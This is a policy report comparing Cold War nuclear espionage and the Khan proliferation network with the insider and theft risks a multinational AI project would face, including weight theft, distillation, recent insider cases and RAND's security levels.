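Khan's purchasing network gradually became an exporter. Iran became its first major customer in 1987 and later told inspectors that it had bought centrifuge designs and sample machines. In 1994 and 1995 the network sent Iran two containers of P-1 centrifuges, an older model that Pakistan was replacing, and by 1996 it had also sent the P-2 drawings.

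An intermediary also offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment in October 1990. Iraqi officials feared a sting, much as Beria had feared disinformation, but asked for a sample. They later said they never received one.

Inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003 and recognised a Dutch design with distinctive modifications. They later found blueprints based on the German G-2, according to Arab News' *New Iranian Nuke Secrets Revealed*. In Libya they saw two types of centrifuge equipment, which diplomats said clearly followed URENCO's Dutch and German designs (Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* covers both countries). A diplomat told Arab News that Iran and Libya "bought the same stuff from the same people".

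Iran admitted in November 2003 that middlemen, some of them Pakistani, had supplied it with drawings and components. In February 2004, Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Many experts doubted his claim that he had acted without his government's knowledge, and Pakistan did not let outsiders question him.

The evidence about North Korea is weaker because inspectors had no machines to examine. American officials said Pakistan had traded centrifuge technology for missiles in the late 1990s, but Pakistan denied any official nuclear cooperation. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges. The visit confirmed that it had a centrifuge programme but did not show how much of it had come from Khan.

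### Why Libya failed with the same designs

Libya received much of the same technology as Iran but never enriched any uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) gives the fullest account. Khan first offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but a senior Libyan official thought it would require too much money and technical skill. Around 1990, Libya bought information on the simpler centrifuge and decided it had overpaid.

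In 1997 the network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and the parts for 200 more. Libya took until October 2000 to run a single machine successfully. It then began to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had completed none by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. In the Los Angeles Times article *Details told of Libya's nuclear bid*, the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis said that the Libyans could not even get the centrifuges they had bought to work. This is slightly too harsh, since they did get one working, but they never had a functioning plant.

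Libya also ordered 10,000 of the more advanced centrifuges. Starting in December 2002, suppliers in several countries sent large quantities of parts, but none of the rotating parts, which are essential to a centrifuge, arrived.

The network also gave Libya a bomb design, apparently of a Chinese warhead tested in 1966. Albright and Hinderstein say that it included at least 95 per cent of the drawings, and that these were precise enough for Libya to make most of the components. The IAEA concluded that Libya could not make them. Its judgement deserves more weight here because its inspectors had examined Libya's capabilities.

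### The two cases compared

| | Soviet Union | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| What it obtained | Plutonium bomb design, diffusion research, facts about plutonium | Centrifuge designs, manufacturing details, supplier contacts |
| What it still lacked | Uranium, reactors, enrichment plants | Precision industry, materials, a bomb design |
| Time to first result | About four years from the start of the crash programme to the first test | Date of first enrichment uncertain; first test more than 22 years after Khan left |
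| Onward spread | Nuclear aid to China in the 1950s; how much of it came from stolen material is unclear | Sales to Iran and Libya, and probably North Korea; an offer to Iraq |

The Soviet Union could use the stolen secrets quickly because it already had good physicists and was willing to put hundreds of thousands of people to work on the remaining work. Pakistan needed foreign companies at almost every stage, which slowed its programme but also left Khan with suppliers who wanted more business. Once Pakistan had better machines, he also had surplus centrifuges to sell.

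Buyers with different resources got very different results. Iran mass-produced a version of the simpler centrifuge for its plant at Natanz, while Libya got little from its purchases except crates of parts.

Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, but it could not undo the spread of the designs. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on bomb design, was in electronic form. Such files are easy to copy, as stolen model weights would be, and an inspector who collects one set cannot know how many others exist. Even hardware was missed when Western governments seized centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya in October 2003. According to the Arms Control Association, they overlooked another container of parts on board.

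The Dutch investigators who reported in 1980 could assess only what Pakistan had gained. Iran became a customer only in 1987, and inspectors did not see the Iranian and Libyan machines until 2003 or later, more than 27 years after Khan left the Netherlands.

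## Do partner staff leak more than a host country's own staff?

Three of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos were Americans. The fourth, Klaus Fuchs, belonged to the British Mission, which was so small that one spy gave it a much higher rate of espionage than the American staff. No other case allows such a direct comparison between a host's own staff and a partner's. But the British rate is based on one man, and the size of the difference varies with who is counted.

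### Spies on the home side

Los Alamos National Laboratory names the three Americans as Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Other Americans spied elsewhere in the Manhattan Project, and at least two British citizens leaked from London.

| Person | Job | What they could see | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theodore Hall | Physicist, Los Alamos | The plutonium bomb and how it worked | 1995 |
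| David Greenglass | Army machinist, Los Alamos | Parts for the implosion experiments | 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician, Los Alamos | Probably the bomb's electronics | 2019 |
| George Koval | Army technician, Oak Ridge and Dayton | Production of polonium for the bomb | 2007 |
| Russell McNutt | Engineer at a contractor in New York | Layout of the gaseous-diffusion plant | 2009 |
| Melita Norwood | Secretary at a metals research association, London | Her employer's papers on metals for Tube Alloys | 1999 |
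| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | Possibly the 1941 report on the uranium bomb | 1979, though his atomic role is disputed |

Hall was 18 when he joined the laboratory. Like Nunn May, he said he wanted to prevent an American monopoly. Beria feared disinformation, and Hall's description of the implosion bomb gave him a source independent of Fuchs.

A rule that admitted only native-born Americans would not have excluded Koval. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family, and returned to the United States as an agent of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army then drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge.

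The evidence against McNutt comes mainly from notes that a former KGB officer took from the agency's files. According to these notes, Julius Rosenberg, Greenglass's brother-in-law, suggested that McNutt take a job with the company designing the diffusion plant, and passed on McNutt's first material in February 1944. The KGB wanted McNutt to move to Oak Ridge, but he refused because he had a business and a sick wife in New York. The FBI investigated him in 1950 and 1951 without finding conclusive evidence.

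Like Maclean, Norwood and Cairncross got their access by handling papers for more senior people, and neither had a scientific role. Norwood typed and filed for a director who advised the British atomic project. Cairncross worked for Lord Hankey, the minister whose committee reviewed the 1941 uranium report.

### One spy in 19

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *British Mission* puts the number of British scientists there at 19. Piccolo also uses 19, although her article counts 15 British nationals and names seven refugees, a total of 22. With 19 members, the rate is 5.3 per cent.

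The American staff is harder to count. *Scientists in uniform*, an article on the army's technical soldiers at Los Alamos, says their unit, the Special Engineer Detachment, had 1,823 men by 1945. The laboratory also employed American civilians, so the American staff numbered at least 1,823. Three spies were therefore no more than about 0.16 per cent of it, about one thirty-second of the British rate.

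But a single case in a group of 19 says very little about the underlying risk. Let p be the chance that any one member of such a group is a spy. The usual 95 per cent interval leaves out values of p that would make the actual result very surprising. At the lower end, there is only a 2.5 per cent chance of finding one spy or more:

1 − (1 − p)^19 = 0.025, so p is about 0.13 per cent

At the upper end, there is only a 2.5 per cent chance of finding one spy or none:

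(1 − p)^19 + 19p(1 − p)^18 = 0.025, so p is about 26 per cent

The British Mission's result is therefore compatible with a risk anywhere from roughly 0.1 per cent (one in 800) to 25 per cent (one in four). The same method gives an American range of about 0.03 to 0.5 per cent, so the two ranges overlap.

If the four known spies had been placed at random among the 19 Britons in the British Mission and the 1,823 Americans, at least one would have been in the Mission about 4 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, at least on this way of counting.

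### Whom to count

The British sent scientists, while the American figure includes many people who did more routine technical work. Spivey (2025), in *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project*, describes the detachment as mainly soldiers with scientific and technical backgrounds, but only about 29 per cent had degrees, which would be about 529 men. If we leave out Greenglass, the machinist, and compare the Mission only with these graduates, the probability that at least one of the three remaining spies would be in the Mission by chance is about 10 per cent. Adding American civilian scientists, who also belong in this comparison, would lower that probability.

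People also calculate the Mission's rate because Fuchs was in it, which biases the rate upward. A group of 19 with a known spy has a rate of at least 5.3 per cent, however trustworthy partner staff are in general. Including partner staff at other sites, whether or not anyone found a spy there, reduces this bias. The figures below include about 35 British scientists at Berkeley and about 150 people at Montreal who were not Canadian recruits.

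| Group | Proven or widely accepted spies | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Mission, Los Alamos | 1 | 19 | 5.3% |
| British scientists at Los Alamos and Berkeley | 1 | About 54 | 1.9% |
| The same, plus non-Canadian staff at Montreal | 2 | About 200 | 1% |
| All American staff, Los Alamos | 3 | At least 1,823 | 0.16% or less |
| American graduates, Los Alamos | 2 | At least 529 | 0.38% or less |

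The partner rate is higher in every version, but it falls from about 32 times the host rate to less than three times. Other choices would widen the gap again. The third row would have three spies if Pontecorvo spied at Montreal, and its count would rise further if it included the French scientists who told de Gaulle about the bomb.

The count also depends on its date. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, point out that until 1995 the public knew of only two Los Alamos spies, Fuchs and Greenglass, one Briton and one American. The count is now one Briton and three Americans. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that an informant exposed one of the three, Seborer, to the FBI in 1955, after he had moved to the Soviet Union. Any spies still undiscovered are more likely to be American, because there were so many more Americans and investigators looked closely at the British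 Mission after 1949.

A count of spies also doesn't measure how much each one gave away. The laboratory's historians still consider Fuchs by far the most damaging of the four. Without partner staff, Los Alamos would have had three spies instead of four, but it would have avoided its worst single loss.

### When the largest partner leaks

To US allies, American staff are partner personnel, and one of them leaked British and Australian secrets. Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor at the US National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of secret files in 2013. Some described how GCHQ, the agency's British counterpart, tapped undersea cables. A British official told the High Court that material seized at Heathrow from a journalist's partner contained about 58,000 highly classified British intelligence documents. Other files showed that Australia had tried to monitor the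 Indonesian president's telephone, and Indonesia recalled its ambassador.

Britain and Australia had not vetted Snowden and could not have removed him. The United States had been in much the same position with Fuchs, but Snowden was working in his own country and gave the files to the press rather than to a foreign intelligence service.

Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, helped maintain a military computer network. He posted classified documents to an online chat group, apparently to impress its members, and they spread across the internet in 2023. Some described Ukrainian forces and the presence of British and other allied special forces in Ukraine. In November 2024 an American court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

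Americans have also betrayed partners' secrets to foreign governments. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, describes two cases. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, gave a businessman secret information about Taiwan's military communications. Bergersen believed it was going to Taiwan, but the businessman sent it to China. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor in Hawaii, told his Chinese lover about a secret meeting between the United States and South Korea.

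The largest member of an alliance usually has the most people with access, so it can produce most of the leaks even if each of its employees is less likely to leak than a partner's. This happened at Los Alamos. Snowden and Teixeira worked with computer systems, which gave them access to far more documents than their jobs required.

### How much does birthplace matter?

A larger set of cases reduces the problem of small numbers but doesn't solve every other problem. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, 890 of them foreign-born. The annual chance of being an identified spy was about one in 2.2 million for a foreign-born person and one in 13.1 million for a native-born American, so the foreign-born rate was almost six times as high.

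More than half of the 1,485 had broken arms-export law, and many were not spies in the usual sense. In 281 of those cases, the weapons went to people in Mexico, probably drug cartels or other criminals. Without the arms-export cases, the rates for foreign-born and native-born people differ by a factor of just under five.

Individual countries also differ widely from the average. Nowrasteh divides each birthplace's share of the identified spies by its share of the United States population. The ratio was 16 for people born in China, 0.5 for native-born Americans, 0.3 for people born in Canada and 0.2 for people born in Britain. People born in Canada and Britain, the two wartime atomic partners, were therefore less likely than native-born Americans to be identified as spies.

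That result understates the risk from allies. Nowrasteh's population figures include visitors such as tourists, who have little opportunity to spy. He also warns that prosecutors may ignore spies from friendly countries or have them quietly sent home. Since he counts the general population rather than people with clearances, his figures cannot show whether a cleared British scientist is a greater risk than a cleared American one.

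Ancestry is a poor guide to who will spy, even where birthplace seems to matter. Of the 276 people who spied for China, 65 were native-born Americans, and most of those were white. People of Chinese descent made up a slightly smaller share of native-born spies than of the native-born population.

### Access, belief, money and grievance

Herbig's study covers 209 American citizens who committed espionage or related offences. It leaves out foreign partner staff and cases that never became public. But it has much more detail on motives and access, and groups the offenders by when they began offending.

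Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 23 (34 per cent) were naturalised citizens, compared with 21 per cent of those who began before 1980 and 16 per cent of those who began in the 1980s. The study has no figures on how many naturalised citizens held clearances, so the increase may partly reflect the government hiring more of them.

Herbig uses "divided loyalties" to mean putting another country or cause before the United States. Among offenders who began spying since 1990, this was a motive for 17 of the 23 naturalised citizens and 13 of the 44 people born in the United States. Foreign origin therefore seems to affect why people spy, but many native-born spies had the same motive. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years without taking money.

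The atomic spies were even less divided by nationality. Fuchs was German, Nunn May and Norwood were British, and Hall and Greenglass were American, but all of them had communist beliefs or sympathies. Political belief would have been a much better single warning sign than nationality for both host and partner staff, but screening for it would also have excluded many loyal people, including some the project badly needed.

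Money became less important as a motive after the Cold War. It was the only or main motive for 63 per cent of those who began spying in the 1980s and 37 per cent of those who began later. Two-thirds of the later group received nothing, but they were not necessarily idealists, because many spies in the study were caught before anyone could pay them. Grievances, usually about work, were the only or main motive for 15 per cent. Greed and resentment can affect any workforce, and nothing in Herbig's figures suggests that either is more common among partner staff.

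Access does not always require a clearance. In the later group, 29 offenders had no clearance when they began. Across all periods, 62 offenders had no clearance, and 21 of them relied on an accomplice who had access. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, transcribed the notes and documents her husband brought home. Even if a government vets its own employees and a partner's equally well, it can therefore still miss a spouse or a friend.

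The period and the target seem to matter more than any of these differences between people. Roughly four million Americans held clearances in 2015. Herbig's figures include 37 people who began spying between 1990 and 2015 while holding one, or between one and two a year. That suggests about one known spy a year per three million cleared people. Wartime Los Alamos had three American spies in about two years, a rate of between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 a year, which is more than a thousand times higher.

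Some of that gap reflects better evidence, since VENONA and the KGB files exposed spies who might otherwise have stayed hidden. Some of it also arises because many of today's clearance holders see little that a foreign government would want. But the Soviet Union was an ally during the war, communism attracted many young scientists, and no secret was more valuable than the bomb. Anyone running a programme that important would have to expect attempts to recruit both host and partner staff.

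Neither database covers partner staff who inform their own government, as the French scientists at Montreal did. If such leaks count, partner staff are almost certainly more likely to leak than the host country's own staff. There is too little evidence to tell whether they are also more likely to leak to an outside power.

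## What could leak from a joint AI project?

A joint AI project would hold several kinds of secret, and staff could take some of them out much more easily than others. The most valuable would probably be the model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without understanding how its makers trained it. Unpublished training methods are useful only to people who can apply them, but a researcher can take them out by remembering them.

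### Who would be inside

Researchers have published several plans for governments to develop advanced AI together. The three described here are proposals, not accounts of existing projects.

The most specific plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research organisation published as unfinished work. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding states would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. One or more companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, would develop the models under contract, in data centres spread across the founding states. Other countries could buy shares, and China would be encouraged to do so. Every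 country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on the board.

The insiders in such a project would include contractors' employees, like Khan, and data-centre staff in several countries. Board members and their officials would handle papers like those Maclean saw.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with strong AI skills, pool their computing power, data and researchers without the United States or China. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than those two, and the partnership would try to "call home" many of them. Some presumably work for American companies now and would arrive knowing their employers' methods, so the project could receive leaked secrets as well as lose its own.

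The third proposal is for a European laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it start with the countries of the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Universities and companies would do some of the research, but in-house teams would handle work that needed more security. New members could join at a lower tier, without full access to the sensitive technology. Whichever country hosted the laboratory, most of its scientists would probably be partner personnel from other member states.

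### Five kinds of secret

| Asset | Who needs access | How it could get out | What a thief still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A small technical team; others can use the model without seeing them | Copying a very large file | Computing power, and the model's structure |
| Algorithmic secrets | Many researchers and engineers | Memory, notes, conversation, a change of job | Computing power, data and skilled staff |
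| Training data | Data engineers and labelling contractors | Copying in bulk | Computing power, training methods and skilled staff |
| Evaluation results | Testers, and governments deciding on a release | Reports and briefings | Access to the model, to exploit its weaknesses |
| Plans | Executives, board members and officials | Documents and overheard meetings | Nothing, if the aim is to negotiate or compete |

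### Copying the weights

The Soviet Union had to find uranium, build a reactor and separate plutonium before it could use the bomb design that Fuchs supplied. By contrast, a thief who copies an AI model's weights gets the finished product without paying to train it. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost about $6.6 billion by 2028.

According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how AI companies could protect their weights, a thief who has the weights still needs the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure the designers chose before training, and an expert might be able to work it out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). At that rate, processing a million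 tokens, or about 750,000 words, would cost less than five dollars.

RAND expected the weights of leading models to take up terabytes of storage, which gives the owner some protection because unauthorised copying is easier to notice. But copying a two-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take only about four and a half hours. The file would also fit on a pocket-sized drive, whereas Frauenknecht needed crates to remove his Mirage drawings from Sulzer.

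Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND study, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in AI laboratories does not require direct access to the full weights. Researchers can send questions to a model, and even adjust it, through software that never shows them the weights, so few people need to be able to copy the file. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people with access to a few dozen at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

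RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked for good, citing reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. That employee was in much the same position as partner personnel, since a customer that Mistral trusted had chosen the employee.

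### Methods that fit in a researcher's head

RAND considered a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights. The architecture contains much less information, more people need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it. The same is true of many algorithmic secrets, such as a cheaper way to train a model or the knowledge that a promising approach has failed.

These secrets help the recipient build later models as well as copy the present one. Suppose a new method halves the computing power needed for training. A rival who learned it could save 3.3 billion dollars on the 6.6-billion-dollar run projected for 2028, and more on the next run. The rival would still need data, a large data centre and engineers able to make the method work. Strong researchers could use such a secret quickly, as the Soviet physicists did, but a country in Libya's position might get nothing from it.

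AI companies already lose knowledge when people change jobs. Mint reports that OpenAI and Apple are in litigation over claims that departing employees took confidential files to their new employer, and that xAI has sued an engineer who went to OpenAI. Even if a court orders someone to return files, they still know what they learned. Seconded scientists would pose the same problem when their postings ended, as the members of the British Mission did when they went home and helped Britain build its own bomb.

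### Data, test results and plans

Training data would usually be a less attractive target. RAND notes that developers often collect it from public sources or buy it from companies that also sell to others. The exceptions are answers and corrections written by paid experts, which are expensive to produce, and any confidential records that member states contribute. Abecassis and colleagues want members to pool both kinds of data. A leak of hospital records would mainly harm the patients, even if the thief never trained a model.

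Evaluation results show what a model can do and where it fails. A rival could use them to judge how far behind it was, and a criminal could use a list of weaknesses to get dangerous help from a model already released to the public. A company can keep such results within a small group, but a joint project would find that difficult. Under Forethought's plan, two-thirds of the founding members would have to agree before the project deployed a model or released its weights. Governments could hardly vote sensibly without the results, so the results would have to go to nine capitals.

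Plans would include budgets, negotiating positions and orders for computer chips. A rival who knew how many chips the project had ordered could estimate the size of its next training run, much as uranium figures helped governments estimate how many bombs a country could build.

### How long would a stolen model stay valuable?

A thief with few chips could run a stolen model but could not run thousands of copies at once or train a successor quickly. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. China could therefore make much more use of stolen weights than most countries, even with American limits on advanced chip sales. But a state can buy or rent small amounts of computing power far more easily than Libya could obtain the rotating parts of a centrifuge.

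A stolen model may also give only a short lead. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues wrote that some openly released models nearly matched the best closed ones in certain capabilities after three months, although open models were generally more than six months behind. If the lag were six months and the thief needed two to get the model working, the advantage would last about four months, until anyone could download an equally good model.

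This makes theft less damaging than the loss of a bomb design, which stayed valuable for decades, but it is less reassuring for a joint project than for a company today. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to restrict the open release of the most powerful models, which would lengthen the lag. Under Forethought's proposal, which goes further, members would ban the training of leading models outside the project and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If the ban worked, no open model would catch up, and a stolen copy would stay valuable for much longer.

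Forethought also wants the project to be able to pause for a few months if the technology becomes dangerous. A thief with the latest weights could keep developing the model during the pause. Even a lead of four months might matter then, especially if the model could help design its successor.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy much of what a model does without recruiting anyone. In distillation, the rival sends the model a very large number of questions and trains a second model to give similar answers. The second model has its own weights and learns only what the answers reveal, so it may be worse than the original.

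In September 2026, American law enforcement and intelligence officials accused Chinese companies of using distillation to copy the intellectual property of American AI laboratories (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*). According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI had earlier suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation to build its R1 model. Researchers have also recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Nevo said in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its secrets.

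Better vetting would not stop outsiders from learning a good deal about a publicly released model by querying it. Partner staff therefore add less risk once a model is public. They add the most risk for unreleased models and the methods behind them, which customers cannot query. Forethought's plan would give cheap but restricted access to countries that agreed not to train leading models of their own. That might reduce their reasons to steal, but it would also give more people a chance to distil the models.

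### A hidden recorder at OpenAI

The best-known recent cases of alleged or proven theft by AI company staff come from single companies. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, was arrested in October 2026. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that he was charged with secretly installing a recording device in a company meeting room. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a law on secret recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

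Prosecutors added in a court filing on 23 November that they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings from that September on the engineer's computer, many of them about possible trade secrets (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). He had apparently uploaded some to an online storage service. Prosecutors also said he had a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company, and had often been in touch with people connected to the Saudi government while he was recording.

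Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, says that the secret recordings of OpenAI meetings ran to more than 160 hours and included a meeting with a foreign government. The defence described Alfozan, the Saudi engineer, as an over-curious tinkerer and said prosecutors had offered no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence. The court has since released him on bond (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

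The reported allegations concern conversations and documents, not model weights. If they are true, the material was closer to what Maclean handled than to what Fuchs handled. A recorder in a meeting room can capture plans that nobody has written down, and limits on copying files would not prevent this.

Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, one of OpenAI's AI tools, about the company's meetings with a Saudi AI firm and a Saudi ministry. The reports do not include the answers he received. An AI assistant that can search all of an organisation's messages could undo compartmentalisation, because one employee could collect in minutes information that the rules had divided among many people. A joint project would have to limit what its AI assistants could read on each user's behalf, as well as what the user could open directly.

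### Linwei Ding's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. The Justice Department announced his arrest in March 2024 and accused him of taking trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. According to Business Today, prosecutors said he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. The files covered the chips, networks and software that Google used to train large AI models.

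ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that, according to prosecutors, Ding copied material into a note-taking application, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. Google learned of some uploads only in December 2023, about 19 months after the uploads allegedly began. Prosecutors also said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as though he was there.

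Like Khan, Ding took knowledge of how to build and run the facility, and he had founded a company in China that planned to reproduce it. Prosecutors obtained a document that said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Such knowledge takes much longer to use than stolen weights, because the recipient has to buy the chips, build the data centre and train its own model.

Ding was convicted in January 2026. The judge later set aside the economic-espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that he had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. His seven convictions for stealing trade secrets remained. The judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay a fine and restitution totalling more than $214,000. Fuchs received 14 years in prison. A joint project that relied on criminal penalties to deter its staff would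 have to consider how hard it can be to prove which government, if any, a thief meant to help.

Both men were foreign nationals, but two cases are too few to show whether foreign staff are more likely to leak. Mint reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers originally came from China. A joint project should therefore be compared with a purely American project that used the existing workforce and so depended on many people whose early lives American investigators could not easily check.

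The two cases also don't show how common such theft is. Mint quotes Randy Watt, whose consulting firm assesses security threats, as saying that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". That is a guess, and Watt has a commercial interest in such warnings, but Ding's uploads did go unnoticed for more than a year.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND grouped attackers by their resources and described the protection that a company would need against each group.

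| Level | What it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Level 3 is the first security level meant to protect against insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at level 2. To reach level 3, the company would cut the number of people with access to the weights, make the rest work through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and run a programme to detect insiders.

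Level 3 would probably not be enough against someone like Fuchs. He worked with a foreign intelligence service that could supply couriers, money and instructions, so he belongs with state operations at levels 4 and 5. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribing employees, extorting them and placing a spy among job applicants. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

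The draft treaty in Forethought's proposal defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal even through a state-level cyberattack. That is at least as demanding as RAND's security level 5. The definition mentions only cyberattacks, so a bribed engineer could still steal the weights from a project that met it.

RAND designed its security levels to protect model weights and left the security of training data, source code and architecture for other studies. A visiting scientist could still take algorithmic secrets home from a project that had reached level 5. RAND presented the levels as guidance, not as a complete standard, and expected its advice on defences specific to AI to change quickly.

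RAND mostly assumes that state theft involves a foreign government working in secret. It warns that companies will find their weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home. Under Forethought's plan, several governments would have project data centres on their territory, within reach of their own police and intelligence services. Forethought's main worry here is that the United States might seize the data centres once the project had succeeded, which is partly why it proposes splitting the encrypted weights among the founding states.

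## Does the risk of a leak rise with the number of member states?

A joint AI project would probably become more likely to leak as more states joined, because new members usually bring more people who need access. Much of the added risk would disappear if the project gave existing posts to the newcomers instead of adding staff. Some would remain, because each new government could divert secrets or handle them carelessly.

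### The case for a small membership

Forethought favours an international project but lists "More actors, which could make infosecurity harder" among its drawbacks compared with a project run by the US government alone. It does not develop the point, but the atomic and URENCO cases show how extra members can weaken security. Every member has its own vetting service, contractors and officials, and a hostile power needs only one of them to be careless. A state's own precautions do not protect the secrets it shares with a careless partner, as West Germany discovered when Khan read its centrifuge designs at a Dutch plant. Leaks also become harder to trace when each government investigates its own people and decides how much to tell the others.

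Some new members add more risk than others. Forethought chose the Five Eyes countries as founders partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Admitting a state with that experience is probably safer than admitting one without it, although Prime and Delisle both leaked from inside the Five Eyes.

Forethought thinks an international project could be more secure than regulated private companies, because governments would be more involved. A project with several members might therefore leak more than a purely American government project but less than the companies that hold the model weights today.

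### The case for counting people

The number of states may matter less than how many people can see a secret and how well they are vetted. Most of the later alliance leakers worked in their own countries, and three of the four known spies at Los Alamos were Americans, although the small British Mission had a higher proportion of spies. If access and vetting do matter more, a nine-state project in which 50 people could copy the weights might be safer than a national project in which 500 could.

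This argument assumes that a project can choose its staff on security grounds. Governments that pay for a project usually want posts for their own citizens and reports for their own ministers, so the number of people with access tends to grow with the number of member states, even if no rule requires it. When American officials tried to bring Britain into a joint weapons programme in 1949, they offered British and Canadian scientists places in every part of the work.

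### Could membership remove the motive to steal?

A state that shares in the results has less reason to steal them. After France stopped delivering Israel's Mirages, Israel obtained the engine drawings through a Swiss engineer. France was not a party to the Quebec Agreement when French scientists working at Montreal told de Gaulle about the bomb.

Forethought applies this reasoning mainly to countries outside the project. Those that agreed not to train leading models would share 10 per cent of the project's equity and could trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade. A country could therefore receive most of the benefits without sending anyone to work inside the project, which would reduce its motive to steal.

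The argument that admitting a state prevents theft is strongest for states that want the weights and have the means to steal them, such as China. But other members would be least willing to trust those states with access. New Zealand would probably not try to steal the weights, so admitting it would prevent little theft.

A share of the profits does not satisfy a government that wants to be independent. Britain was the junior partner in the wartime atomic work, with limited access to the big plants, and afterwards wanted its own bomb. Under Forethought's plan, the United States could decide most questions by itself, so another member might want a private copy of the weights in case the partnership failed.

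### A simple model of the risk

Suppose that N people have access to a secret for t years, and that each has the same small chance, λ, of leaking it in any one year. If they act independently, the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − λ) multiplied by itself Nt times, which is very close to exp(−λNt). The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

P = 1 − exp(−λNt)

The expected number of leaks is λNt. The table uses a λ of one in 10,000, a period of five years and, at first, 200 people per state. These inputs are all invented, so the results illustrate how the risk changes but do not predict it.

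| Arrangement | People with access | Expected leaks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 200 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Five states, 200 people each | 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Nine states, 200 people each | 1,800 | 0.9 | 59% |
| Nine states, 200 people in all | 200 | 0.1 | 10% |
| The same 200, with one state's staff ten times as likely to leak | 200 | 0.2 | 18% |

In the first three rows the risk rises only because the workforce grows. When nine states share the original 200 posts, the risk falls back to 10 per cent. In the last row, a single weak partner holds only a ninth of the posts but nearly doubles the chance of a leak, because its 22 or so people carry as much risk as about 222 ordinary ones.

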